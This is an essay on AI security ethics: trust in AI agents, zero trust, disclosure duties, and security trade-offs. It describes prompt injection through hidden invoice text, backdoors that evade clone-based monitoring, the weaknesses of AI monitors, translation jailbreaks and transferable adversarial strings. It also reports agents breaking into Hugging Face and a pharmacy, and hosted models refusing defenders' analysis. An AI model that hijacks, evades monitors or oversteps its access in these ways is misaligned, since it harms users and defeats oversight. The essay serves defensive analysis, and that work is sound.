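Taddeo and colleagues define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party carries it out. Unlike Baier's notion of trust, theirs does not involve goodwill. Such trust is justified only if one can estimate how likely the other party is to behave as expected. An AI system's past behaviour does not predict how well it will resist future attacks, and it cannot rule out that the system is already corrupted. The system's inner workings are hard to inspect, and a skilled attacker may change its behaviour too slightly for anyone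 to notice. Taddeo and colleagues cite a study in which corrupting 8% of the data given to a drug-dosing system could change the doses of half its patients by about 75%.

They do not conclude that organisations should stop delegating tasks to AI. They recommend reliance, by which they mean delegation with some control, including the power to stop the task. For critical infrastructure such as power and water, they set three requirements:

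- Suppliers should develop models in-house and collect the training data themselves.
- They should train the models against simulated attacks.
- They should monitor each system constantly by comparing it with a clone, a second copy that runs in controlled conditions and undergoes regular mock attacks. If the two behave differently, staff receive an alert.

Taddeo and colleagues admit that these measures may cost too much for ordinary commercial products. A care home, for example, couldn't train its own language model. In-house development also protects mainly against outsiders, and it did not stop OpenAI's own agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

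The clone is hard to use with today's agents. Two copies of a language model can respond differently to the same email because the software usually selects words partly at random. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that for well-built systems even the smallest difference could set off an alert, but with language models this would produce constant alerts. The clone would also have any backdoor that was in the model before the supplier copied it. If both copies encountered the backdoor's trigger, both would misbehave, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

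Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 recorded actions in less than five days. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 147 hours, or more than 18 eight-hour working days.

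Painter said that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This makes constant monitoring affordable but creates two problems. Hostile text that manipulates an agent may also manipulate a monitor that reads it. The monitor will also raise many false alarms for each real one, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 95 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 would be real.

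Taddeo and colleagues are right that a good record cannot justify unsupervised use, but few organisations can afford the remedy they propose. The care home would do better to have a person check the few actions that could do serious damage, such as the first payment to a new account, and make other dangerous actions impossible. If there are only two new accounts a week, the manager has time to telephone the supplier about both. The home would still leave the agent's routine work largely unsupervised, which is trust by Taddeo and colleagues' definition. This trust is acceptable because a failure could do little damage, even though nobody can show that a failure is unlikely.

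### Verifying every request

Many security specialists already work by a rule called zero trust. In older networks, anyone who got past the boundary could move around freely. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* shifts protection from the boundary to each thing inside the network, such as an account or a file. NIST's definition, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, assumes that an intruder may already be in the network and therefore calls for a separate decision on every request for access.

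The rule suits AI agents because it does not depend on a good record. But a hijacked agent still makes requests under its own name and with valid credentials. When the false invoice leads the care home's agent to order a transfer, the bank's software can confirm that the request comes from the agent and that it has permission to pay, but not whether the payment serves the home or the attacker. Verification therefore protects the home only if the agent's permissions are narrow. RSIS notes that specialists are re-examining zero trust because of AI.

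Strict verification also has a moral drawback when organisations apply it to people. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, describes trust as an alternative to vigilance and threats that frees people from constantly recalculating what others might get away with. She also considers the belief that others mean well to be good in itself. Spencer and Pizio (2024), in *De-perimeterising Zero Trust*, warn that zero trust can encourage suspicion and blame, which discourages collaboration and makes organisations less resilient. A nurse who expects blame may not admit to clicking on a strange link, and the home would lose its earliest warning.

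Baier does not think trust is always good. Members of a death squad may trust one another completely, and a friendly atmosphere can conceal exploitation. But her reasons for valuing trust concern relationships between people, and an AI agent loses nothing when software checks its requests. The home can therefore verify everything the agent does without treating its staff as suspects, though this is difficult because a log of the agent's work also records what the manager asked it to do, and when. The home should tell staff who can read the log and for what purpose.

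Verification also takes away some of what the home bought the agent for. Baier says that to trust people is to give them discretion and to wait before asking them to account for how they used it. The home wanted software that could exercise something like discretion, and each extra check leaves the agent with less of it.

### The agent as a possible insider

Organisations have long had to give access to people who might misuse it. Martin and Mercer, a specialist in protective security and an AI researcher, suggest treating an AI system as a possible insider. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Ryan would object to the word "betrays", but the comparison works without it, because legitimate access lets an insider do harm whatever its motives.

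Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders by how deliberate their actions are, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide what they do, when the problem began, and how much access they have. By these measures, a model with a backdoor is like a spy who takes a job to steal secrets. An agent hijacked by an invoice is more like an honest clerk tricked by a fraudster. The pharmacy break-in is like an employee breaking the rules to meet a deadline. Vetting before recruitment might catch the spy but would do little to prevent the other two cases.

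The table compares measures organisations use for human staff with their nearest equivalents for AI agents. The equivalents come mostly from Martin and Mercer.

| Measure for human staff | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CV and references | A model card (a document describing the model's purpose and test results) and its reputation among users | The developer usually writes the model card |
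| Criminal record check | A register of past wrongdoing by AI systems, which a public body could keep | A new version may behave differently from the one on record |
| Psychological assessment | Large numbers of automated tests | Tests are cheap to repeat, but a model may behave differently under test |
| Monitoring, and concerns raised by colleagues | Activity monitoring, and checks by models from other vendors | Copies of one model share its weaknesses |
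| Limits on access | The same limits | Agents often need access to far more data than a person does |
| Warnings that misconduct will be found out | Warnings to outsiders who might hijack the agent | The warning deters the attacker, not the agent |

Limits on access carry over best to AI agents, partly because they work even when nobody understands how the insider makes decisions. Martin and Mercer warn about privilege creep, in which employees accumulate access over the years because nobody cancels their old permissions. The same can happen with an agent if its users grant it a new permission whenever it reports that it cannot finish a task.

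Vetting works less well for AI agents than for human employees, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent with a single update, while a person rarely changes that much overnight. Martin and Mercer therefore want organisations to check upgrades as carefully as new systems.

Security departments also depend on colleagues to notice and report odd behaviour. In early 2025 Martin and Mercer wrote that AI systems generally did not interact with one another. That is now out of date, since most of the agents on the shared message board joined in the Hugging Face attack. Ten copies of one model therefore don't provide the independent checks that ten colleagues could. Using checkers from different vendors, as Martin and Mercer advise, helps provided that the vendors' models don't share the same weaknesses.

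Of the security measures used for people, deterrence and accountability are the hardest to apply to AI agents. An employee may resist temptation because she fears losing her job, but nobody has shown that the threat of punishment would restrain an AI agent. Human security practice is also a weaker guide than its long history suggests. Martin and Mercer admit that much of it rests on limited evidence, and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy".

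### How readily people follow machines

People's stated attitudes are a poor guide to how they behave around machines. Ryan cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they were fearful about AI. Experiments suggest that many people will nevertheless do what a machine tells them.

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot made obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the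 way they had come in.

A 2017 experiment by Serena Booth and colleagues at Harvard tested security more directly. A remotely controlled robot waited outside locked student residences and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot carried food and claimed to be making a delivery for an invented company, 16 of 21 let it in. Seven of the eight participants who thought the robot might be a bomb threat still helped it inside.

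Both experiments were small and were done at universities, where people may assume that a robot is harmless or that a researcher is watching. They don't show how a care-home manager would treat an agent she has used for a year. But they count against the idea that users will become wary enough to protect themselves. In the fire experiment a recent failure made no difference, and in the Harvard experiment a plausible story about food greatly increased the robot's success. The thief's invoice also relies on a familiar business routine.

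In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they were replacing approval with supervision rather than simply paying less attention. This evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the product and programmers can judge code better than most people can judge an agent's work. Supervision also works only when a mistake is visible in time to stop it, so it would not help against an instruction hidden in white text that leads to an immediate payment.

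### What developers owe to users and victims

If users cannot detect a hijacking and tend to follow machines anyway, they depend on the developer to tell them when something is wrong. Health professionals have a similar obligation, called the duty of candour, to tell patients about harm from their care without waiting for them to ask. Care homes in England have had such a duty in law since 2015. An AI developer's legal duty to report an incident varies from place to place, but the moral reasons to report it do not depend on the law.

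Baier's 1991 lectures discuss several principles proposed by T. M. Scanlon that can help explain the duty. One requires people to take care not to give others false expectations that they might rely on, if doing so could lead to heavy losses. Another requires people who have created such expectations, through deceit or carelessness, to take steps to prevent the loss. If a developer sells an agent as safe for paying bills without testing it properly, and then learns that hidden text can hijack it, the developer has to warn its customers.

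The duty should also cover a developer whose claim was reasonable when it was made. Once the developer knows the claim is false, customers continue to take the risk only because the developer stays silent. Baier's earlier article suggests a test: proper trust should survive when both parties become aware of it. Customers' trust fails this test if they would stop using the agent once they learned what the developer knows.

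These principles explain a developer's duties to users better than its duties to victims. Hugging Face had formed no expectations about OpenAI's tests, and the care-home resident may never have heard of the developer. The developer has a duty to them simply because it caused the damage and may be the only one who knows whom to contact. A driver who damages a parked car should leave a note for the same reasons, even though the owner never relied on him. If an agent has entered a stranger's computer, the damage may also still be getting worse.

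Users need to know which versions are affected, what the agent could reach, and what to switch off. Victims need to know which systems the agent entered, what it copied, and which passwords it obtained. They also need enough of the records to check the developer's account themselves, and eventually an explanation and an apology. Other developers and the public can learn from the incident too. Painter urged companies and the US government to publish more about unwanted behaviour by agents, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a case others could learn from.

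A developer should warn a victim as soon as it has good reason to believe that its agent got into the victim's systems, even if it can't yet fully explain the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026 before it knew whose agents were responsible, so a company can speak before it has a full explanation. A mistaken warning wastes some hours while the other organisation changes its passwords, but waiting for a complete report may leave stolen passwords working for weeks. By this standard, the 84 days that passed before Australia's government learned of the access to its Medicare portal were far too long, unless nobody had discovered the access until shortly before the government learned of it.

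### When delay is justified

The best argument for delay is that attackers can learn how to exploit an unrepaired flaw from a public description of it. If 10,000 care homes run the same agent and a repair will take a week, publishing the hidden text today could expose all of them. Security researchers therefore usually report flaws privately first. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

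This is a reason to keep the technique secret for a time, but not to keep users ignorant of the danger. The developer can tell households to turn off automatic payments until Friday without explaining how the attack works. The warning may still give attackers a hint, but without it households cannot protect themselves at all. The argument for secrecy is even weaker when an agent has already entered someone's system, because a private message to one victim reveals little to anyone else.

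Prompt injection also makes it harder to say when the delay should end. A developer can disclose an ordinary software flaw once most customers have installed the repair. If prompt injection has no complete repair, a developer that waits for one will never disclose the flaw. The developer should instead set a date by which it will explain the weakness and the best available precautions.

The Cline case shows the risks of both reporting a flaw privately and publishing it. Adnan Khan warned Cline privately, to no effect for 39 days, but Cline responded within half an hour once he published. The publicity may have alerted the intruder who attacked eight days later, but the credential that Cline had failed to cancel would have stayed exposed for longer if Khan had kept quiet.

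Developers can also have honest reasons to delay disclosure for a few days, such as a request from the police or doubt about which customers are affected. But a developer that sets its own delay has the same conflict of interest as one that decides when to resume a paused test, since bad news costs it sales. It can reduce the conflict by publishing its disclosure deadlines before any incident and by telling an outside body at once when it decides to delay. Customers could then check whether the developer kept its promises. A record of kept promises would be better evidence than a thousand correctly paid invoices, because it would show how the people in charge behave when honesty costs them money.

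## Is security a value in itself, and when should it give way to others?

A developer that publishes a flaw in its AI agent helps customers protect themselves but may also help thieves. Security also conflicts with privacy, fairness and openness in other ways. How much weight security deserves depends partly on whether it is good in itself or only for what it protects.

### Where ethics codes place security

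Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The reviewers treated security as a sign of non-maleficence, along with words such as "safety", "harm" and "precaution", rather than as a principle of its own, and mentioned data security under privacy. A document could therefore count towards the 60 for non-maleficence without mentioning security.

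A later Council of Europe review of 116 documents (2020) found growing agreement on the same five principles but sharp disagreement about what to do in practice.

Tuovinen and Halunen compare six well-known codes, most of which place security under a broader heading.

| Code | Heading that covers security | What the code asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Safety | Systems that stay safe and secure for as long as they operate |
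| UNESCO's Recommendation | Safety and security | No unwanted harms and no weaknesses open to attack |
| Montréal Declaration | Prudence | Strict standards of reliability, security and integrity |
| IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design | Human rights; awareness of misuse | Safety and security, with attention to hostile attacks |
| EU expert group's guidelines | Prevention of harm | Robust systems that are not open to malicious use |
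| AI4People | Non-maleficence | Security as part of avoiding harm |

Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that security is necessary but not sufficient for several ethical principles, and perhaps for all of them. An attacker who poisons the training data of a system that ranks job applicants can make it discriminate, so the system needs security to be fair. But a system that nobody can tamper with may still discriminate because of how its developer built it. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since an insecure system can remain fair until somebody attacks it, although nobody can be sure that it will.

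On this reading, security has instrumental value, meaning that it is good because of what it protects. If a government keeps a list of journalists to arrest, protecting the list better makes matters worse. Instrumental value can still be great. A patient with a heart monitor cares about its security only because she wants to stay alive, but that gives her a strong reason to care.

*Ethical Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2021) defines security as the inverse of risk. Security therefore comes in degrees, and a claim to have made a system secure is incomplete until someone specifies which risk has fallen and for whom. Tuovinen and Halunen ask whether security protects the operator or the people affected, since protecting one does not always protect the other. For example, a care home that keeps quiet about a break-in protects its reputation while its residents remain exposed.

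### Five principles for judging security work

*A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics* (Formosa, Wilson and Richards, 2021) proposes five principles for deciding such cases. Beneficence means using security technology to improve people's lives, and non-maleficence means not using it to harm them. Autonomy means letting people make informed decisions about how the technology is used in their lives. Justice covers fairness, equality and impartiality. Explicability requires that people can understand the technology and know who is accountable for it.

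Four of the principles come from medical ethics, and AI4People had already added explicability for AI. Formosa and colleagues prefer them to general moral theories because the theories conflict and are hard to apply to details. For example, it is hard to work out from the dignity of humanity whether a company may hack back at an attacker.

Security is missing from the five principles because they are standards for judging security work. Formosa and colleagues summarise rival frameworks, one of which makes security a principle alongside privacy, fairness and accountability. Another has fifteen principles and lists accountability twice. Security's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence about its importance.

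The five principles have no fixed ranking, because their weight varies with the situation. Formosa and colleagues mainly want to help professionals notice conflicts between them, and leave how to resolve those conflicts mostly to judgement in each case.

### Explanations that help attackers

If an AI system rejects a person's application for a place in a care home, they have good reason to ask why. But an explanation of how the system makes decisions also shows an attacker which inputs to change.

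Suppose a system scores invoices for signs of fraud by multiplying each of 200 features by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. A fraudster who can submit any combination of features, but sees only the scores, needs 201 attempts to work out the formula. One attempt with every feature set to zero reveals the constant, and each weight takes one more. If every score came with a list of how much it would change with each feature, one attempt would be enough.

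Most models are more complicated, but in 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues proved a related result for a simple kind of neural network. If an attacker can see explanations of this sort, the number of attempts they need does not grow with the number of inputs.

Tuovinen and Halunen cite research showing that explanation methods make AI systems more open to attacks that degrade their performance or extract sensitive information. They see this more as a reason to defend such systems with particular care than as a trade-off. Secrecy is becoming a weaker defence. Happe and colleagues warn that publishing the code of an AI hacking tool helps criminals remove its safeguards, but add that language models can now convert compiled programs back into source code.

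The rejected applicant and the fraudster need different information. The applicant needs to know why she was rejected, and perhaps what would have changed the result. An auditor needs to examine the whole model but can keep it confidential. The operator can limit how many explanations each account can request, though a fraudster with many accounts could get around this limit. So although security is a good reason to keep all 200 weights from strangers, it hardly justifies telling the applicant nothing.

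### Monitoring that costs privacy

Security and privacy usually support each other. A resident's medical letters stay private only if the home controls who can open them. The two conflict when the home protects itself by watching what people do. To find out whether a hidden instruction has hijacked the AI agent, an investigator may need to see everything the agent read, including those letters.

A complete log can also reduce security, because it gives a thief a second copy of the letters to steal. But deleting it early can destroy the records needed to investigate an incident. The Australian government learned of an AI agent's access to its Medicare portal after 84 days, by which time a home that erased its logs after 30 days would have nothing left to examine.

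The home can ease the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It might keep a list of payments, recipients and times for a year, but delete the text of messages after a month unless an alert gives a reason to keep it. It could also allow only an investigator to open the messages. If nobody noticed an attack within the month, the home would still have a record of what the agent did but would have lost the words that caused it. That loss seems acceptable, because the people who write to the home have not agreed to have their messages stored for its protection.

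How seriously security conflicts with privacy depends on what privacy means. Formosa and colleagues consider a system administrator whom investigators ask for an employee's personal information. Handing it over infringes privacy if privacy is a right against interference, but a specific request in a criminal investigation may not if privacy is freedom from arbitrary surveillance. For this reason they treat privacy as part of all five of their principles instead of adding it as a sixth. On the second definition, reading one mailbox after an alert is much easier to justify than reading every mailbox to look for possible threats.

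### Robustness that protects some groups less

Adversarial training is a common defence against altered images. The developer repeatedly looks for small changes that fool the model, then trains it to answer correctly despite them. This makes the model harder to fool on average, but the benefit can be very uneven.

In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues at Michigan State University tested an image classifier after such training. It correctly identified 93% of ordinary car pictures and 67% of those altered to fool it. For cats the figures were 65% and 17%. The training data contained equal numbers of each, and models with ordinary training did not show the same gap on unaltered pictures. The defence had therefore made the classifier much worse at recognising cats than cars. Roughly, the training makes the model ignore small differences, and recognising some categories depends more on those differences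 than recognising others.

Misclassifying a cat wrongs nobody, but Vedant Nanda and colleagues reported in the same year that face classifiers can be easier to fool for some races and genders than for others. If a security system had the same disparity as the car and cat classifier, an average would hide it. With 90% of users in the group that gets 67% and 10% in the group that gets 17%, the overall figure would be 62%.

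Language models have had a similar problem. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by trying several languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure does not describe current models. But the case shows that uneven protection can endanger everyone, because an attacker can choose whichever language works best.

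Developers can measure resistance to attack separately for each group and report the worst result as well as the average. Xu and colleagues proposed a training method that narrows the gap between groups. If a gap remains, the deployer has to consider what the defence is for. A defence with slightly lower average resistance may be fairer than one that leaves one group with almost none.

Ordinary security measures can be unfair too. Formosa and colleagues give the example of complicated logins that keep elderly people from their own health records, although elderly people may need those records most. A care home could let a resident choose between a code sent by phone and help from a member of staff who knows her. A fraudster could exploit the second option more easily, but a resident who cannot use the code would otherwise be locked out of her own records.

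### Open models and guarded access

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed a drawback of guarded access, because hosted models refused to analyse the attack records and the company had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work, and that the Chinese company Z.ai makes GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours rather than the usual days.

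According to Fortune (2026), the choice of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack, but the reason the guarded models refused is more important. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) explains, the providers could not distinguish launching an attack from responding to one. A better filter would not fully solve this. A defender and an attacker may submit exactly the same commands, so the provider also needs to know who is asking.

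Hugging Face gained a second advantage by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines: it could keep the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. With a hosted model, it would have had to send them to another business during the break-in.

Some evidence also supports guarded access. Happe and colleagues report that small models that people can run locally are becoming competitive at hacking, which until recently required the most advanced hosted models. They describe JadePuffer (July 2026) as the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out entirely by itself. They also mention that someone used an open-source agent framework to hack Thailand's finance ministry. These cases do not show how many attacks depend on open weights. Happe and colleagues expect AI hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, although the agents may eventually make good defence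 available to more people.

Open weights also don't guarantee the user's safety. In Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection than closed ones. A care home that ran such a model itself would keep its residents' letters away from outside companies, but a thief might find it easier to hijack the home's agent.

Both sides of this dispute are arguing for security, but for different people. Guarded access protects potential victims from criminals who lack a capable model, while open weights let defenders work without a provider's permission. Providers could reduce the conflict by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. This would suit a company like Hugging Face better than a small business that has never needed a security team. Criminals could also steal a verified account. For models far more dangerous than those already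 available, guarded access is the more cautious choice, because a developer can open access later but can't withdraw published weights. If criminals already have an equally capable model, refusing to help defenders achieves very little.

### Disguises against face recognition

Some people attack AI systems to protect themselves, unlike the criminals and malfunctioning agents discussed so far. Face-recognition software converts an image of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists. Tuovinen and Halunen describe researchers who defeated such systems with specially made spectacle frames and with stickers on a hat or the face. In a 2016 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, patterned frames usually made the software mistake a male researcher for the actress Milla Jovovich.

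Someone might wear such frames to a lawful protest to keep the police from recording that she was there. The main objection is that a democratic society lets its authorities decide how to keep public places safe. If anyone may disable the system whenever they disagree with it, so may someone with a warrant out for his arrest, and the cameras cannot tell him from the protester.

The protester can reply that the cameras collect information about her without her consent, and that she would be opting out. As Tuovinen and Halunen point out, her case is stronger if she has no criminal purpose. She also has much less power than the authorities, who can record thousands of faces without asking anybody, and she may have no other practical way to refuse.

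Her reply is more convincing against continuous scanning of a crowd than against an identity check at a border, where the officer has a specific reason to know who she is. It is also more convincing if the authorities are poorly supervised or ignore objections. In either case she should prevent recognition without impersonating anyone, because frames that make her look like a stranger might send the police to that person's home.

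Whether deceiving a security system is justified depends little on the technique. The fraudsters who got past a Chinese tax office's face recognition also deceived a camera, but they did it to obtain $77 million.

### Artists who poison image data

Nightshade is a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before putting them online. A team at the University of Chicago developed it for use against companies that train image generators on pictures collected from the internet. The changes are hard for people to see, but a model that trains on the pictures learns the wrong association. For example, a picture that looks like a dog to a person may have features that the model associates with cats. After training on enough such pictures, the model produces a cat when asked for a dog.

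In the developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a leading image generator's response to one such request. So few are enough because even a collection of billions of images contains relatively few of any one idea. The effect can also spread to related ideas, so a model whose images of dogs are corrupted may also produce strange puppies and wolves.

Nightshade's developers defend it as a response to unequal power. Artists can ask companies not to collect their work, but companies can ignore them without consequences. Tuovinen and Halunen, writing in 2024, called the legality of training on copyrighted work a grey area and argued that artists have no duty to cooperate with it even if it is lawful. In 2025, one American judge accepted fair use as a defence for training on lawfully bought books, while another rejected it in a case about legal research software.

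This argument is strong because Nightshade has no effect unless someone takes the pictures. An artist who uses it changes her own work, whereas breaking into a company's computers to corrupt its model would interfere with the company's property. But Nightshade may also harm customers who paid for the image generator and took no pictures themselves, as well as researchers who collected the pictures for some other purpose.

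The artist can reduce that harm by stating clearly that she does not permit training on her work, so that anyone who respects her wishes avoids the poisoned images. If she does, using Nightshade against companies that ignore refusals seems justified. The same reasoning would not justify corrupting pictures that people might use to train a medical system, because a patient could suffer because a company ignored an artist's wishes.

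### Security research without an invitation

Security researchers break into systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Formosa and colleagues sort hackers into the three customary groups. White-hat hackers have permission, grey-hat hackers lack permission but don't intend harm, and black-hat hackers want to do damage or exploit what they find.

Good intentions may not protect a grey-hat hacker from prosecution. Randal Schwartz, a system administrator at Intel, tried to crack 600 of the company's passwords without authorisation and succeeded with 48, including a vice-president's. Formosa and colleagues have little doubt that he was acting in Intel's interests, but a co-worker reported him before he had presented his findings. A court convicted him of three felonies, and the convictions were set aside only in 2007. A 13-year-old Australian who broke into Apple's systems, hoping that the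 company would one day hire him, also faced criminal charges, although other companies have paid people for similar work.

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which offer rewards for reports of flaws. Formosa and colleagues count the participants as grey-hat hackers, but this is too sweeping. When a company publishes a list of systems that people may test, participants who keep to the list have its permission. A hacker who tests other systems lacks that permission, even if the company later thanks her.

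The US Department of Homeland Security published an ethical guide for research on computer systems, the Menlo Report, in 2012. It adapts the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth:

- Respect for persons means asking for informed consent, and considering people whom the research affects even if they are not its subjects.
- Beneficence means weighing the probable harms against the benefits and planning for what might go wrong.
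- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means checking the law, being open about methods and results, and being accountable.

Researchers must first work out who would bear the risks and who would benefit. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the care home's agent obeys hidden text. She could send it an invoice with a hidden instruction to reply "banana". The instruction is harmless, but she cannot be sure how the agent will react, and the residents would bear the risk of a mistake. She could learn much the same by installing the agent on her own computer with invented letters. *Agents of Chaos* took a similar approach, testing agents in isolated environments with made-up personal details.

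An uninvited test of a live system is therefore hard to justify unless testing a copy would not answer the question and people face a serious danger that the owner refuses to investigate. Even then, the researcher should stop once she has established that the flaw exists. If the flaw exposes passwords, she needs to retrieve only one to show this, rather than 48.

Outside review could help with these judgements. *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice* observes that university researchers can often consult research ethics boards, which are typically unavailable to practitioners in companies. Happe and colleagues suggest that similar boards could assess a dangerous security model before anyone publishes it. Biologists already have special oversight for research that others could turn into weapons. But setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, while copying a hacking agent costs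 almost nothing, so the review has to come before publication.

### Coordinated disclosure and legal safe harbour

Researchers have long disagreed about what to do with a flaw they have found. Supporters of full disclosure publish it at once, to warn users and force the maker to act. Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, the researcher first reports the flaw privately. The maker confirms it and prepares a repair, and the two agree on a publication date. The researcher publishes the details once users have had a chance to install the repair. If several makers are affected, or one does not reply, a public coordinating body can act as an intermediary.

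The hard case is a maker that does nothing about a flaw, as happened at Cline. Formosa and colleagues think that publishing the flaw may then be appropriate if it would greatly benefit users, for example by letting them switch to another product, and would add little to the risk of an attack. They also ask whether the researcher found the flaw in a justifiable way and whether she promised to keep it secret. These conditions are sensible, but a confidentiality agreement should not silence a researcher permanently while the maker's customers remain in danger.

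A researcher who follows all these steps may still face a lawsuit or lose her account. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it is unclear how far it protects someone who studies whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous answers, since she may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

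In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer researchers two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the developer's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour also protects their accounts from being suspended for that research. The technical protection matters because testing a model's safeguards usually means sending requests that the terms of use forbid, and a researcher whose account is suspended can't finish the study.

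Developers may object that criminals would call themselves researchers. A safe harbour can exclude anyone who copies more data than necessary, harms users or demands money for keeping quiet. Prompt reporting is also reasonable evidence of good faith, since criminals rarely report fully what they have done. A harder problem is that the developer decides who qualifies, even though the research may embarrass the developer. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could approve researchers for access.

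Laws against hacking tools can also obstruct research. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, extended their controls to software for breaking into computers. Happe and colleagues report that this hindered routine work, such as sharing details of a flaw with a colleague abroad. The members narrowed the controls after protests from researchers and companies.

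### Flaws in general-purpose models

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company makes the product, agrees that it has a flaw and can repair it. General-purpose AI models often meet none of these conditions.

People disagree about what counts as a flaw. Tuovinen and Halunen found that a public database of AI vulnerabilities listed a case where ChatGPT failed to follow instructions about which words to use. They thought this had little to do with security, but added that almost any failure might matter in some setting. One security team may therefore dismiss a report that another would treat as urgent.

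One attack may also work on several companies' models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of odd characters that got past the models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots from other developers. Someone who finds such an attack should warn all the developers, and perhaps the businesses that have built agents on their models. But each additional recipient might leak it. If each of 200 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%.

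Even a developer that accepts the report may struggle to confirm a repair, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack still works 5% of the time after retraining, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly conclude that the repair worked. If the weights are public, people will also keep using old copies that the developer cannot update.

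In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security bugs, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The centre would spare researchers from working out whom to warn, but it would also hold details of many attacks that still worked, which would make it an attractive target. It could reduce this risk by first telling most deployers only which models were affected and what to switch off, and sending the attack itself to the few developers able to work on a fix.

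## How does an ethical judgement become a security requirement?

It is wrong for a care home to run an AI agent that a single malicious invoice can manipulate into harming residents, but an engineer cannot implement or test that judgement directly. She needs requirements, such as a maximum payment, and a way to check whether the system meets them. Researchers often discuss ethics and security together without connecting them. Neupane and colleagues, for example, survey attacks on robots and ethical concerns about them as separate dimensions. Several methods do connect the two, and they differ mostly in how far they look beyond the operator and in who decides which harms matter most.

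### Threat modelling and abuse cases

Security engineers begin a threat model by describing the system, including the data that passes between its parts and the points where an outsider can influence it. They then consider what an attacker could do at each point. Many use STRIDE, a list of threats that two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). If the care home's agent forwards residents' letters, that is information disclosure, while an attack that stops it from ordering medicines is denial of service.

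The engineers produce a list of threats, usually ranked by likelihood and damage, with a countermeasure for each one worth addressing. The operator's managers normally decide which threats to leave unaddressed.

A use case describes how someone uses a system to do an ordinary task. In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed also writing abuse cases, which describe interactions that harm the system, a participant or another stakeholder. For the care home, one abuse case would describe each step from the hidden text in the invoice to the resident's missed heart tablets. The engineers can then look for the best step to block.

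Both methods depend on what the engineers list as worth protecting. If they list only the bank account and the database, the story will probably end when the money leaves the account, and harm to the resident will count only as possible damage to the home's reputation. Engineers may also overlook the pharmacy break-in, because no outsider is involved. They can avoid this by including the agent itself in the model as a possible intruder.

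### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design starts with the people a technology affects rather than with attackers. Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. Roughly, designers work out whose values are at stake, find out what those people think and do, and examine how the technology's features help or hinder those values. Northeastern University's *Three Modes of Investigation* distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. A passenger in a self-driving car is a direct stakeholder, and a nearby pedestrian is an indirect one.

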